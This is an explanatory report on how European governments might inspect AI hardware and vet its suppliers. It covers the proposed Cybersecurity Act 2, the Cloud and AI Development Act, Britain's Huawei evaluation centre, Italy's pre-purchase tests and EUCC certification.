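# Government and EU inspections of hardware used to develop sensitive AI

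## AI hardware and what an official check could look for

In a government inspection of AI hardware, a public authority examines the chips, servers and data centres that companies and research bodies use to build AI systems. Some people want inspections because they worry about tampered or foreign-controlled equipment in European data centres. Others want to keep advanced chips from reaching a hostile state, or to confirm that AI developers keep to agreed limits. As of December 2026, the European Union has no law dedicated to such inspections, although supplier vetting, product testing and export control each address some of these concerns.

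### Inside an AI cluster

*What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, defines an AI data centre as a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Computers that work together on one training run form a cluster. Most of the arithmetic happens on AI accelerators, which are chips suited to the calculations behind AI models, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Epoch AI reports that Meta, xAI and Microsoft mainly use GPUs from the American company NVIDIA, while Google has its own TPU chips and Amazon has its own Trainium chips.

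NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack, a tall cabinet of servers that work as a single machine, with 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). Each GPU has 336 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA's technical account of the platform. The GPUs in one rack therefore have about 24 trillion transistors in total, and a large data centre has many racks.

Each GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of very fast "high-bandwidth" memory beside it, and each CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of memory attached. During training, the memory holds the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of methods for checking chip designs, lists those parameters among the reasons why accelerators attract attackers.

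Switches carry data between the GPUs in a rack, and network cards and more switches connect the racks to each other. The rack also contains data processing units, which take over networking and security tasks from the main CPUs. Each unit has its own 64-core processor, so it resembles a small server.

Many of these parts run firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts and controls it. Inspectors cannot see firmware by looking at a circuit board. The most powerful firmware belongs to the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart a server, change its settings and install new firmware remotely. In 2023 the US National Security Agency warned that this controller works independently of the server's operating system and stays active even when the server is shut down, so an intruder who takes it over can bypass ordinary security tools.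 AI data centres also face this risk. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by NVIDIA's security researchers, reports 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used controller firmware. That firmware came from another company, American Megatrends, so a server's brand does not reliably show who wrote all the software inside it.

Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 GPUs from NVIDIA's previous generation draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack outside AI. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips and expel the heat outdoors through large chillers. These chillers are visible on satellite images, so an inspector would have little trouble finding a big AI data centre.

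### From design to data centre

NVIDIA designs its chips and uses outside suppliers for wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging, a strategy it calls "fabless" in the *Business* chapter of its annual filing. Making a Blackwell GPU, from the generation before Rubin, involves many suppliers even when production starts in the United States.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC etches the circuits onto silicon wafers at its plant near Phoenix, Arizona, roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for chips this advanced. The wafers then go to Taiwan, some 7,000 miles away, where all of TSMC's capacity for the packaging that Blackwell needs was still located in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. There TSMC cuts the wafers into individual pieces,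 called dies, and mounts two of them with eight stacks of memory on a shared base. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, or from the American firm Micron's factories in Taiwan and Japan. Packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipment. Plants now under way in Arizona and Indiana could bring these steps to the United States in 2028 at the earliest.

Next the packaged GPU goes to a contract manufacturer. NVIDIA (2026), in its *2026 Annual Report*, names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its products. These firms build the trays and racks, which NVIDIA then sells both to end customers and through server makers, system integrators and distributors. Many AI developers rent computing time from a cloud provider instead of owning the machines. The chip's designer, its first buyer, the operator of the building and the chip's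 user may therefore be four separate organisations in four different countries.

Freight companies move the equipment, customs officers see it at borders, and for some destinations the exporter needs a licence first. In February 2026 the US government licensed NVIDIA to send small numbers of its H200 accelerators to particular customers in China, on condition that the chips are inspected in the United States before they ship. The inspection lets officials establish which chips are leaving and how many, but not what happens to them later.

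At the data centre, installers connect the racks to power, coolant and network. Epoch AI points out that vetting everyone who works on a very large site is hard, because construction involves thousands of workers from many employers (about 3,000 were at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025). After installation, technicians replace failed parts and administrators push new firmware through the management controllers, so a clean inspection at the loading dock shows only the device's condition on that day.

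Chip firms used to have employees observe a production run and account for every sealed crate up to delivery, according to *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. This was expensive and open to abuse. Whether a company or a state does the monitoring, it becomes unworkable with millions of chips and with dies from several sources in one package.

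### Four questions a check can ask

"Inspecting the hardware" can mean trying to answer any of these:

1. Is the device genuine and unaltered?
2. Could a foreign state control its supplier?
3. Is it where it should be, with the permitted owner?
4. What is it computing?

Whether a chip is genuine, where it is, and who controls its supplier are largely separate questions. A genuine chip can be in the wrong country, and a chip in the right country can come from a supplier that takes orders from a foreign government. People who argue over inspections often misunderstand each other because they have different questions in mind.

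An official check could examine whether a device is genuine, looking for counterfeits, altered firmware and hardware Trojans, which are hidden, deliberate changes to a circuit. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI developers, would have organisations test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host computer cannot access the chip's protected memory, that the chip rejects firmware without a valid signature, and that its remote attestation works, meaning that the device can produce a signed report proving its identity and the firmware it runs. Passing these tests shows that the security features work, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the chip. According to the 2026 survey of chip verification, flaws introduced before fabrication can stay undetected until the hardware is in use.

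A reviewer can assess who controls a supplier without opening the hardware, by looking at the company's ownership, the laws that bind it and its own suppliers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reproduces a control from the US standards body NIST under which such reviews cover "foreign ownership, control or influence" and draw on company documents, public information and intelligence. A security service may well know things about a supplier that no laboratory could find out. The European Commission's proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 also starts from this kind of supplier risk. It is hard to decide where a review should stop. For the Blackwell GPU above, a thorough one would have to cover not only NVIDIA but also TSMC, the memory makers, the assemblers and whoever wrote the controller firmware.

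Location is a newer concern. Scott Best of Rambus, a company that makes security technology for chips, told Semiconductor Engineering that the industry had always cared whether a chip was authentic and how it had reached the customer, but now also has "a diversion problem". His example is a system picked up in Canada and flown to North Korea. Authenticity tests don't help with this, because a smuggler wants a genuine, working chip and has no reason to tamper with it.

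The hardest thing to check from outside is what the chips are computing. Even with the right hardware in the right building, Epoch AI notes, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using it. A visitor to the data centre sees the same racks whether they are training a weapons model or doing routine work. Researchers who study how states could verify an agreement on AI have therefore looked for technical evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running part of a developer's work in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. But both sides would then need confidence that no firm in the supply chain had planted a weakness in that data centre's chips, which is a particularly demanding version of the question of whether hardware is genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers avoiding part of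 this problem by putting the verification equipment in separate devices, so that nobody has to rely on the AI chip to report on itself.

### What "sensitive AI technologies" can mean

"Sensitive AI" has no single legal definition. The usual European starting point is the *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023; number 2023/2113 in European Sources Online). It lists ten areas and identifies four as the most likely to carry sensitive and immediate risks: advanced semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. The three criteria were how far a technology can transform other fields, how readily it serves both civil and military purposes, and whether it could be used to violate human rights.

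An AI cluster falls under two technology areas in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas* (2023). The annex lists high-performance computing and cloud computing under artificial intelligence, along with language processing, computer vision and object recognition, and it lists processors under semiconductors. The Commission called these examples a likely focus for risk assessment but did not mean them to be exhaustive.

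The list does not create any inspection powers. The Commission asked member states to join it in assessing the risks, and wrote that no conclusion could yet be drawn about any particular policy instrument. The list mainly concerns technology security and leakage, meaning the loss of know-how to outsiders. The Commission treats the physical and cyber security of critical infrastructure as a separate risk category, and a tampered server in a European data centre seems to belong there.

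US export controls restrict chips according to measures such as total processing performance and memory bandwidth. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of powerful models. A defence ministry might care mostly about who the user is. The hardware alone does not show whether the work is sensitive, since the same NVIDIA systems that train language models also run climate forecasts, drug discovery and online advertising. An inspection law for "sensitive AI" would have to base its test on the chip, the model, the user or some combination, and the number of buildings it covered would depend heavily on that choice.

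### The bodies that might do the checking

- Security services are states' domestic intelligence bodies, such as Belgium's State Security (VSSE), and they investigate espionage and foreign interference.
- National cyber agencies, such as France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI, advise governments and companies on protecting computer systems.
- Export licensing authorities decide which controlled goods may leave, and for whom; the Bureau of Industry and Security does this for AI chips in the United States, and each EU member state has an authority of its own.
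- Customs authorities control goods as they cross the border.
- The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, and its AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises and coordinates.

Much of the recent work by intelligence and cyber agencies on AI and research security consists of advice and requests for information. The Record's *EU wants universities to work with intelligence agencies to protect their research* describes a recommendation by EU member states that intelligence services brief research organisations or give them liaison officers. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published by New Zealand's cyber agency (NCSC-NZ) in March 2026, counts infrastructure and hardware as part of the AI supply chain that organisations should secure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's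 *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations* lists the partners in this guidance, which include South Korea's National Intelligence Service and the NSA but no agency from an EU country. The list shows that cyber agencies and intelligence bodies are less separate in practice than on paper.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its enforcement powers under the AI Act in 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are also evaluating Chinese models themselves on secure infrastructure, though these tests examine the models rather than the machines that run them.

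## The case for vetting suppliers instead of devices

Supporters of supplier vetting doubt that testing a device on delivery reveals much about how it will behave in later years. A secure accelerator rejects firmware without a valid signature, but the manufacturer issues the signatures, so this check doesn't stop the manufacturer from changing the firmware. Suppose a laboratory takes a server apart in March and finds nothing wrong, and in April the manufacturer sends out a signed update for its management controller. The server installs the update, and the laboratory's report then describes software that the server no longer runs. On this view, a government should put less effort into inspecting devices and more into finding out who can give orders to the company that holds the signing key.

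EU institutions call this danger a non-technical risk, meaning one that comes from a supplier's exposure to a foreign state rather than from a flaw in the product. In 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report on the Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the member states stressed factors such as "undue influence by third States on suppliers and providers". The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and civil society groups, similarly considers supply-chain security more than a narrow technical question, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*.

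The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, shows how much damage an update can do. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in a genuine, signed update, and about 18,000 customers installed it. But SolarWinds had no known ties to Moscow, so a review of its ownership would have cleared it. Supplier vetting does little about makers that a hostile state has broken into, though it does deal with those that such a state can command.

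There is less evidence that states do command suppliers in this way. In the dispute over the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, Western governments never published proof that Beijing had used Huawei's updates to attack a European network. Supporters of restrictions point instead to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. They also argue that waiting for proof is too risky, because a country would need years to replace its phone network, while a hostile update takes only minutes.

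### From 5G to every critical sector

Europe first applied this reasoning to mobile networks. In January 2020 the NIS Cooperation Group, in which member states work with the Commission and ENISA, published recommended measures known as the 5G toolbox. It advised governments to assess each supplier's risk profile, including its links to a foreign state, and to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network. It also advised operators to buy from more than one vendor.

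The EU's 5G security toolbox was not binding. In June 2023, the Commission reported that only ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. It said at the time that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, but operators in countries without restrictions could keep buying from both.

In February 2026 the group issued a second toolbox, this one for information and communication technology (ICT) supply chains generally. According to Portugal Global's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security*, it describes risk scenarios and recommends assessing critical suppliers, using several vendors and reducing dependence on high-risk ones. Like the first toolbox, it is advisory. The Commission had already proposed a much stronger measure, the Cybersecurity Act 2 (CSA2), on 20 January 2026. Charalambous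 and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, call CSA2 the natural next step from the 5G toolbox. It is a large step, since it would turn recommendations for one industry into binding rules for 18 sectors.

The United States began banning suppliers sooner. Section 889 of its defence authorisation act for 2019 stops federal agencies from buying telecoms and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE, and from contracting with firms that rely on it. A 2019 executive order gives the Commerce Department a wider power to block technology deals with suppliers that answer to a "foreign adversary". In 2024 the department used this power to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling new software and updating software that customers already had. A US regulation lists the adversary countries, which include China and Russia. European governments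 have been unwilling to publish such a list.

### How the Commission's scheme would work

CSA2's supply-chain rules cover organisations in the sectors listed in NIS2, the 2022 EU directive that sets cybersecurity duties for critical sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. The process starts with a risk assessment under Article 99, which the Commission or at least three member states can ask the NIS Cooperation Group to carry out on a particular supply chain. The group has six months to identify the main threats and weaknesses and to propose which equipment matters most. If the Commission sees a significant threat that calls for action, it can consult the member states and do the assessment itself.

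Article 100 of the January text would let the Commission designate a country as a cybersecurity concern. The Commission would consider whether the country makes companies report vulnerabilities to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, and whether courts and democratic controls can correct the problem. It would also look for cyberattacks run from the country that its government won't or can't help to stop. The reporting test closely fits China, though the article does not name it. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days.

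The definition of a high-risk supplier depends on this designation. Under Article 104, the Commission maps the companies that sell the relevant parts, checks where each is established and who owns and controls it, and lists those that belong to a designated country, its companies or its citizens. A supplier can respond to the preliminary findings. If it misses the deadline for providing information, the Commission may conclude that the designated country controls it. Nobody has to open a device or show that a particular product is unsafe.

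High-risk suppliers would lose access to EU cybersecurity certificates, to standard-setting in cybersecurity and to public contracts for the most important equipment. For other buyers, a ban takes two more decisions. The Commission must identify the "key ICT assets" under Article 102, taking into account:

- whether the equipment has an essential and sensitive function
- whether its failure or compromise could cause serious disruption across the EU or leak data
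- whether buyers depend on a small number of suppliers
- the results of the risk assessment.

The Commission can then use Article 103 to stop certain types of organisation from using high-risk suppliers' parts in those assets, after a transition period. It makes both decisions through implementing acts, which are binding measures that a committee of member-state representatives votes on first. National governments therefore keep some control, though less than over a national ban.

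Article 103 also includes milder measures that do not require a high-risk supplier. The Commission could make operators disclose their suppliers, diversify their supply, stop sending data to non-EU countries or employ only staff whom national authorities have vetted. It could also order technical measures subject to a third-party audit, such as cutting off remote access, monitoring the network and "testing of hardware and software". So the EU's main proposal for vetting suppliers also allows for testing devices, with checks by an outside auditor who need not be a state inspector.

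In an emergency, the Commission can also act against a single company without designating its home country. If the company's products pose a significant non-technical risk to the economy or society of at least three member states, the Commission can ban them after consulting the governments.

A supplier from a designated country can ask for an exemption under Article 105. It must show "with clear evidence" that its safeguards rule out any possible undue interference by that country. This is hard to prove because it concerns future events. The Commission decides within nine months and can attach conditions, including regular third-party audits. It charges a fee for the request and publishes the names of the companies it exempts.

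Telecoms operators face stricter rules. An annex to CSA2 already lists the key ICT assets of mobile, fixed and satellite networks, and Article 111 directly bans the use of high-risk suppliers' parts in those assets. Under Article 110, mobile operators would have at most 36 months from publication of the supplier list to remove existing parts. The Commission would set the deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later.

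Under Article 115, the organisation that uses the equipment would pay the fines, not the supplier. The maximum is 1% of worldwide annual turnover for failing to disclose suppliers as ordered, 2% for breaching the other milder measures and 7% for using banned parts. For a cloud company in a group with €10 billion in turnover, 7% would be €700 million. National authorities would enforce the rules, with powers that include on-site inspections.

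### The retreat on naming countries

Governments liked most of CSA2 but not how it would identify high-risk suppliers. The Council of the European Union reported in May 2026 that they wanted a clearer method for identifying key ICT assets and high-risk suppliers, and that several had asked its lawyers to examine the proposal's legal basis. Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* describes a debate on 9 June in which several telecoms ministers called the supplier rules the most sensitive part of the proposal. *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (Tar, 2026) reports, from a document setting out governments' views, that by July many wanted more say over supplier lists, country designations and emergency measures.

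Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) relays a Politico report that the 27 governments went further in late November and dropped country designation from their version of CSA2, for fear that Beijing would retaliate against European trade. Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers could still face restrictions. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) says that regulators would now focus on individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Wider security assessments of strategic sectors would cover risks linked to non-EU countries without singling out any one country.

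Under the January text, a company is listed because of where it is established or who controls it, which the Commission can determine largely from corporate records. Without designated countries, someone has to explain why a particular company is dangerous. That probably means more evidence per case, more lawsuits and a bigger role for intelligence, since a company register does not show whether a government has pressured a firm's engineers. The January articles on supplier lists give security services no role of their own, although national authorities would have to share relevant information with the Commission when asked.

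The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised it and suggested that refusing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's geopolitical influence. His view matters because CSA2 needs the agreement of both Parliament and the governments. Markéta Gregorová of the Greens is steering the text through Parliament as rapporteur for the industry committee, which leads on the file. As of early December 2026, CSA2 is still a proposal, and country designation could return in the negotiations.

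### What the scheme could reach in an AI cluster

Not every AI data centre would fall under these rules. NIS2 covers cloud providers and companies that sell data-centre services, so a European cloud firm renting out accelerators would normally be in scope. A developer that trains models only in its own buildings might not be, because the preamble to NIS2 excludes in-house data centres that a company runs for itself. Such a developer could still be covered as, for example, a research organisation. Because coverage depends on the type of organisation, a very sensitive training run in a private facility could fall outside the rules.

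Even if the cluster is in scope, a ban on high-risk suppliers would not affect its accelerators. They look like natural key ICT assets because they do the essential work, hold the model's parameters in their memory, and come from very few suppliers. But the companies that design them, fabricate them and supply their memory are mostly American, Taiwanese and South Korean. None of these countries could plausibly be designated under criteria that cover independent courts and cooperation against hackers.

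The ban would have a limited effect. It could keep Huawei's Ascend accelerators out of European clouds. It could also affect smaller parts, because it covers products that contain a high-risk supplier's components. Chinese firms such as Zhongji Innolight are among the largest makers of optical transceivers, plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light for the cables between racks. An American or European switch with such a module inside could fall under the ban. Lenovo would be a harder case, because it is incorporated in Hong Kong and its largest shareholder is a Beijing holding company, but it builds servers in Hungary.

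High-risk suppliers would also be barred from supplying parts for key ICT assets in EU-funded projects. This could affect the "AI gigafactories", the very large computing centres that the EU plans to support.

Article 104's ownership test also has a gap, because it covers where a supplier is established and who controls it but not where its factories are. An American company's circuit board made in Shenzhen would pass, as would a Taiwanese assembler's server made in China, even though someone on the production line could alter either. A company's nationality is therefore only a rough guide to the risk of a hardware Trojan being added during manufacturing.

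The milder measures in Article 103 could protect AI clusters more than the bans, because they apply regardless of who made the hardware. If a risk assessment found serious weaknesses in the supply chain for AI servers, the Commission could require cloud providers to test their accelerators, cut off remote access and report every supplier. Requiring providers to diversify their suppliers would be harder, because a provider that replaced NVIDIA's GPUs with another company's might still depend on TSMC's factories.

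If control over updates is the danger, supporters of supplier vetting have to account for American companies, which hold far more of that control over Europe's AI clusters than Chinese companies do. One answer is that American courts can restrain the American government, and Article 100 takes such judicial checks into account. Another is that Europe has no real choice for now. That may be true, but it is a reason to accept the risk and does not reduce it.

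### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission addressed dependence on foreign suppliers in a separate proposal, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The proposal responds to a market in which three non-EU companies control over 70% of European cloud computing. It warns that foreign laws could force providers to hand over data, and that a foreign government could interrupt the service. The Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services and require public bodies to buy at the level their work calls for.

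Even the highest of the four levels do not require European chips. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for the levels and place hardware "outside of the scope". The criteria cover where the provider is established, where it keeps its equipment and data, who controls it and what software it runs.

Elsewhere, the Act favours European hardware but never requires it. Under Article 14, the Commission could designate a data-centre project as strategic if it meets at least two of five criteria, only one of which is supporting the use of chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU. Under Article 32, public buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems are to give credit for European hardware when they score bids. But this credit must be "ancillary and not decisive", and where European parts are not feasible, foreign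 parts that strengthen security of supply also count.

The software criteria may cover more of the machine than the Commission's exclusion of hardware suggests. From level 2 upwards, a provider must block remote features in foreign software that could tamper with or disrupt a system, "including during updates". Such interference is the main worry behind supplier vetting. Security-relevant foreign components also need source code audits. At level 4, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026), the provider must keep effective control over all software components and demonstrate that no foreign entity has effective control over their design, development or maintenance.

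The annex takes its definition of software from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which defines it as computer code in general. Read literally, that definition includes GPU firmware. NVIDIA writes and signs the firmware for its GPUs, so on this reading a cloud provider could hardly reach level 4 with NVIDIA's chips, even though the chips themselves are out of scope. The Commission may not have intended this, and a provider would want a clear answer before spending money on a level 4 service.

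### Cost, alternatives and fairness

Telecoms operators have the most immediate complaint, since they would have to remove equipment that works. Le Monde Informatique lists integration and testing among the costs, on top of the new equipment, and describes replacement as a technical problem as much as a financial one. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, citing a document seen by Reuters, reports that EU governments want the 36-month limit for removal to vary with the level of security risk, the state of the network and the alternatives available. The European Economic and Social Committee supports CSA2 overall but warns about the supplier restrictions and insists that the rules remain workable.

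The Commission replies that it would act only where necessary. TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high-risk suppliers* quotes its promise of "targeted and proportionate measures" against foreign interference and critical dependencies. Article 103 partly supports this promise. Before imposing a ban or a milder measure, the Commission must assess the economic and social effects and the availability of other suppliers. It can limit measures to organisations of a certain size, and it must review them at least every 36 months.

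These safeguards help a cloud provider more than a mobile operator. Articles 110 and 111 of the law impose the telecoms ban directly, so no new assessment of alternatives is required first. The governments' request for flexibility is therefore reasonable, but extending the deadline whenever replacement is expensive could leave the equipment in place for as long as the 5G toolbox did.

Reliance on a few suppliers of AI hardware is a reason to treat accelerators as key ICT assets under Article 102, but the shortage of alternatives is a reason not to ban any of those suppliers under Article 103. The Commission could easily find that accelerators are the most critical part of an AI cluster and also the part it can do least about.

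China objects to the principle of vetting suppliers as well as the cost. At a World Trade Organization meeting in June 2026, it called on the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions on countries of concern, non-technical risks and high-risk suppliers. *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, describes non-technical risks as unreasonable and arbitrary grounds for excluding companies from a market. Although China has an obvious interest here, the complaint has some force, because a supplier can fix a flaw in its product but can do very little about its home country's laws.

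As an alternative to vetting suppliers, Yang Fan, a spokesperson for China's trade promotion council, said in July that the EU should follow "technology neutrality and performance-oriented principles", according to Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026). In practice, this would mean judging equipment by what it does, regardless of who made it. Supporters of vetting would answer that the maker can change what the equipment does after it has passed the test.

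## The case for testing devices in a laboratory before use

Judging equipment by what it does, regardless of who made it, has supporters well outside China. They regard a supplier's ownership as a rough proxy for danger. A company register shows who could order an engineer to plant a back door, but a good laboratory can look for the back door itself. Checking ownership also misses many ordinary faults. American Megatrends, for example, would pass any European test of foreign control, yet its controller firmware had 18 vulnerabilities.

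Most official laboratories examine software, firmware, design documents and running devices. Cutting chips open to look for altered circuits is a separate specialty, and few of the schemes below depend on it.

### Britain's Huawei laboratory

The best-documented attempt was the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. The government wanted to limit the risk from Huawei equipment in the country's phone networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but British intelligence had a large say in how it ran. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored their clearances and decided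 which products mattered to national security. In 2017 three recruits failed the vetting after they had started work and had to leave.

The Oversight Board dates from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year Ernst & Young audited whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. They found no major concerns in the audit for 2017, though four of Huawei's hardware deliveries had taken longer than the agreed 12 weeks.

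HCSEC had access to Huawei's source code. Its staff tested individual products and built copies of operators' networks to see how the equipment worked together. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff and completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 the year before. At that pace, it could examine each relevant product about once every two years.

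In 2018 HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone operators. Many were elementary, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors in parts of the software that outsiders could reach. Some serious flaws persisted in newer versions after HCSEC had reported them. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them, but they left openings for many kinds of attacker. This is probably the best evidence for laboratory testing, because a review of Huawei's ownership would have raised concerns about the Chinese government but found none of these flaws.

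HCSEC had more trouble showing that it was examining the right code. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a device runs. The reviewers read the source code, but the phone networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. To show that the two matched, HCSEC had to compile the source code itself and get an equivalent binary, a test known as binary equivalence.

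The first obstacle was that Huawei had been sending only part of its source code. It redelivered all the packages by December 2017, and HCSEC noticed that every new one contained more code than before. HCSEC and Huawei then tried to make repeatable builds of four products. They succeeded with one, a broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks.

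The HCSEC Oversight Board traced the problem to Huawei's build process. The virtual machines that compiled the software contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools gave different results from the same input. HCSEC and the NCSC concluded that redesigning the whole process would be a better use of effort than matching products one at a time. A perfect match would have shown only that the reviewers had the right code. They would still have had to find the flaws in it.

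The Board could therefore give the government only "limited assurance" in 2018 and 2019. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) gave the same level of assurance, although the centre had completed another 42 product evaluations. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) described sustained progress on particular faults, including binary equivalence, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products during 2020. It also disclosed that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed, a weakness made more awkward by Huawei's ownership of the centre.

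In July 2020 the UK government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The Oversight Board had no part in the decision, which followed new American sanctions that cut Huawei off from the chip technology it relied on. The NCSC judged that it could not manage the risk of products redesigned to use substitutes.

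The NCSC saw the hundreds of discoveries as a sign that the arrangement worked, but a critic could point out that eight years of privileged access had ended in limited assurance. Both are right, because the laboratory was good at finding faults but could not certify that none remained.

Copying the Huawei arrangement for AI hardware would be difficult. Huawei let inspectors examine its code because it wanted to keep a valuable market, but NVIDIA has had more demand for its best accelerators than it can meet, so a European government would have less bargaining power. The government would also need consent from several companies, because each supplies some of the firmware in an AI rack.

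### Italy's tests before purchase

HCSEC depended on an agreement with one supplier, whereas Italy has a general law that places the first duty on the buyer. The "national cybersecurity perimeter", created in 2019, is a confidential list of public and private organisations whose failure could harm national security. Before buying certain kinds of technology for its most important systems, a listed organisation must notify the National Evaluation and Certification Centre (CVCN), now part of Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN.

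A 2019 decree-law and an implementing decree of the Presidente della Repubblica (2021), Italy's head of state, set out the procedure:

1. The buyer notifies CVCN of the planned purchase and sends an assessment of the risks.
2. CVCN has 45 days, plus 15 in complex cases, to make preliminary checks and decide whether to impose conditions or tests.
3. If it does, the buyer writes them into the tender and the contract, so that the deal depends on a good result.
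4. CVCN or a laboratory that it has accredited tests the hardware and software within 60 days.

The two stages with a deadline take 120 days at most. Suppliers have to cooperate at their own expense. The defence and interior ministries have their own evaluation centres for equipment they buy for their networks, according to the *Relazione illustrativa*, the explanatory report on the draft regulation.

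The deadlines protect buyers from an indefinite wait, but they also weaken the test, because a buyer can go ahead with the purchase if CVCN misses one. CVCN's capacity therefore matters as much as its powers, and that capacity was slow to develop. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italian National Cybersecurity Perimeter*, a law firm memo from April 2023, notes that the accredited laboratories did not yet exist, nearly four years after the decree-law. Sixty days is also short compared with the reviews at Banbury, where specialists who already had the source code spent years on a few product lines.

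The procedure would cover an AI server only if its buyer were on the list and the server belonged to a listed category. The government's 2021 list of categories mainly covers telecoms equipment, network security products and systems that monitor or control networks and industrial plant. General-purpose AI servers have no category of their own, although a cluster's switches and firewalls could well qualify. The prime minister sets the categories by decree, so Italy could probably add accelerators without a new act of parliament. A private AI developer outside the perimeter would still have no duty to notify.

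### Common Criteria and the EU certificate

Testing every purchase repeats a lot of work when many organisations buy the same product. Certification avoids this by having a laboratory test the product once for all of them.

The main international standard for such tests is the Common Criteria, which governments developed in the 1990s. The manufacturer first writes a "security target", a document that identifies the product and version, specifies which parts will be evaluated, and lists the threats they should withstand. An accredited laboratory then studies the design documents, tests the security functions and tries to break them. A separate certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

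Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thorough the examination was. A higher level means that the laboratory saw more of the design and tested it more rigorously, not that the product has more security features. A separate scale from 1 to 5 rates the vulnerability analysis, and at level 5 the product must resist highly skilled attackers with ample resources.

The EU's version is the European Common Criteria-based certification scheme (EUCC), the first scheme under the EU Cybersecurity Act. ENISA's *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) reports that France's ANSSI issued the first two certificates in spring 2025. The older national schemes in the EU had to stop issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026, according to *One Year of EUCC* by atsec, a private certification body.

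EUCC certificates have two assurance levels. "Substantial" corresponds to levels 1 and 2 of the vulnerability analysis, and "high" to levels 3 to 5. Accredited private bodies can issue "substantial" certificates, but only a public authority or a body it has approved can issue "high" ones. atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* describes a "substantial" certificate for Blancco File Eraser 8.7.1, a program for deleting files, which had an EAL2 evaluation and level 2 vulnerability analysis.

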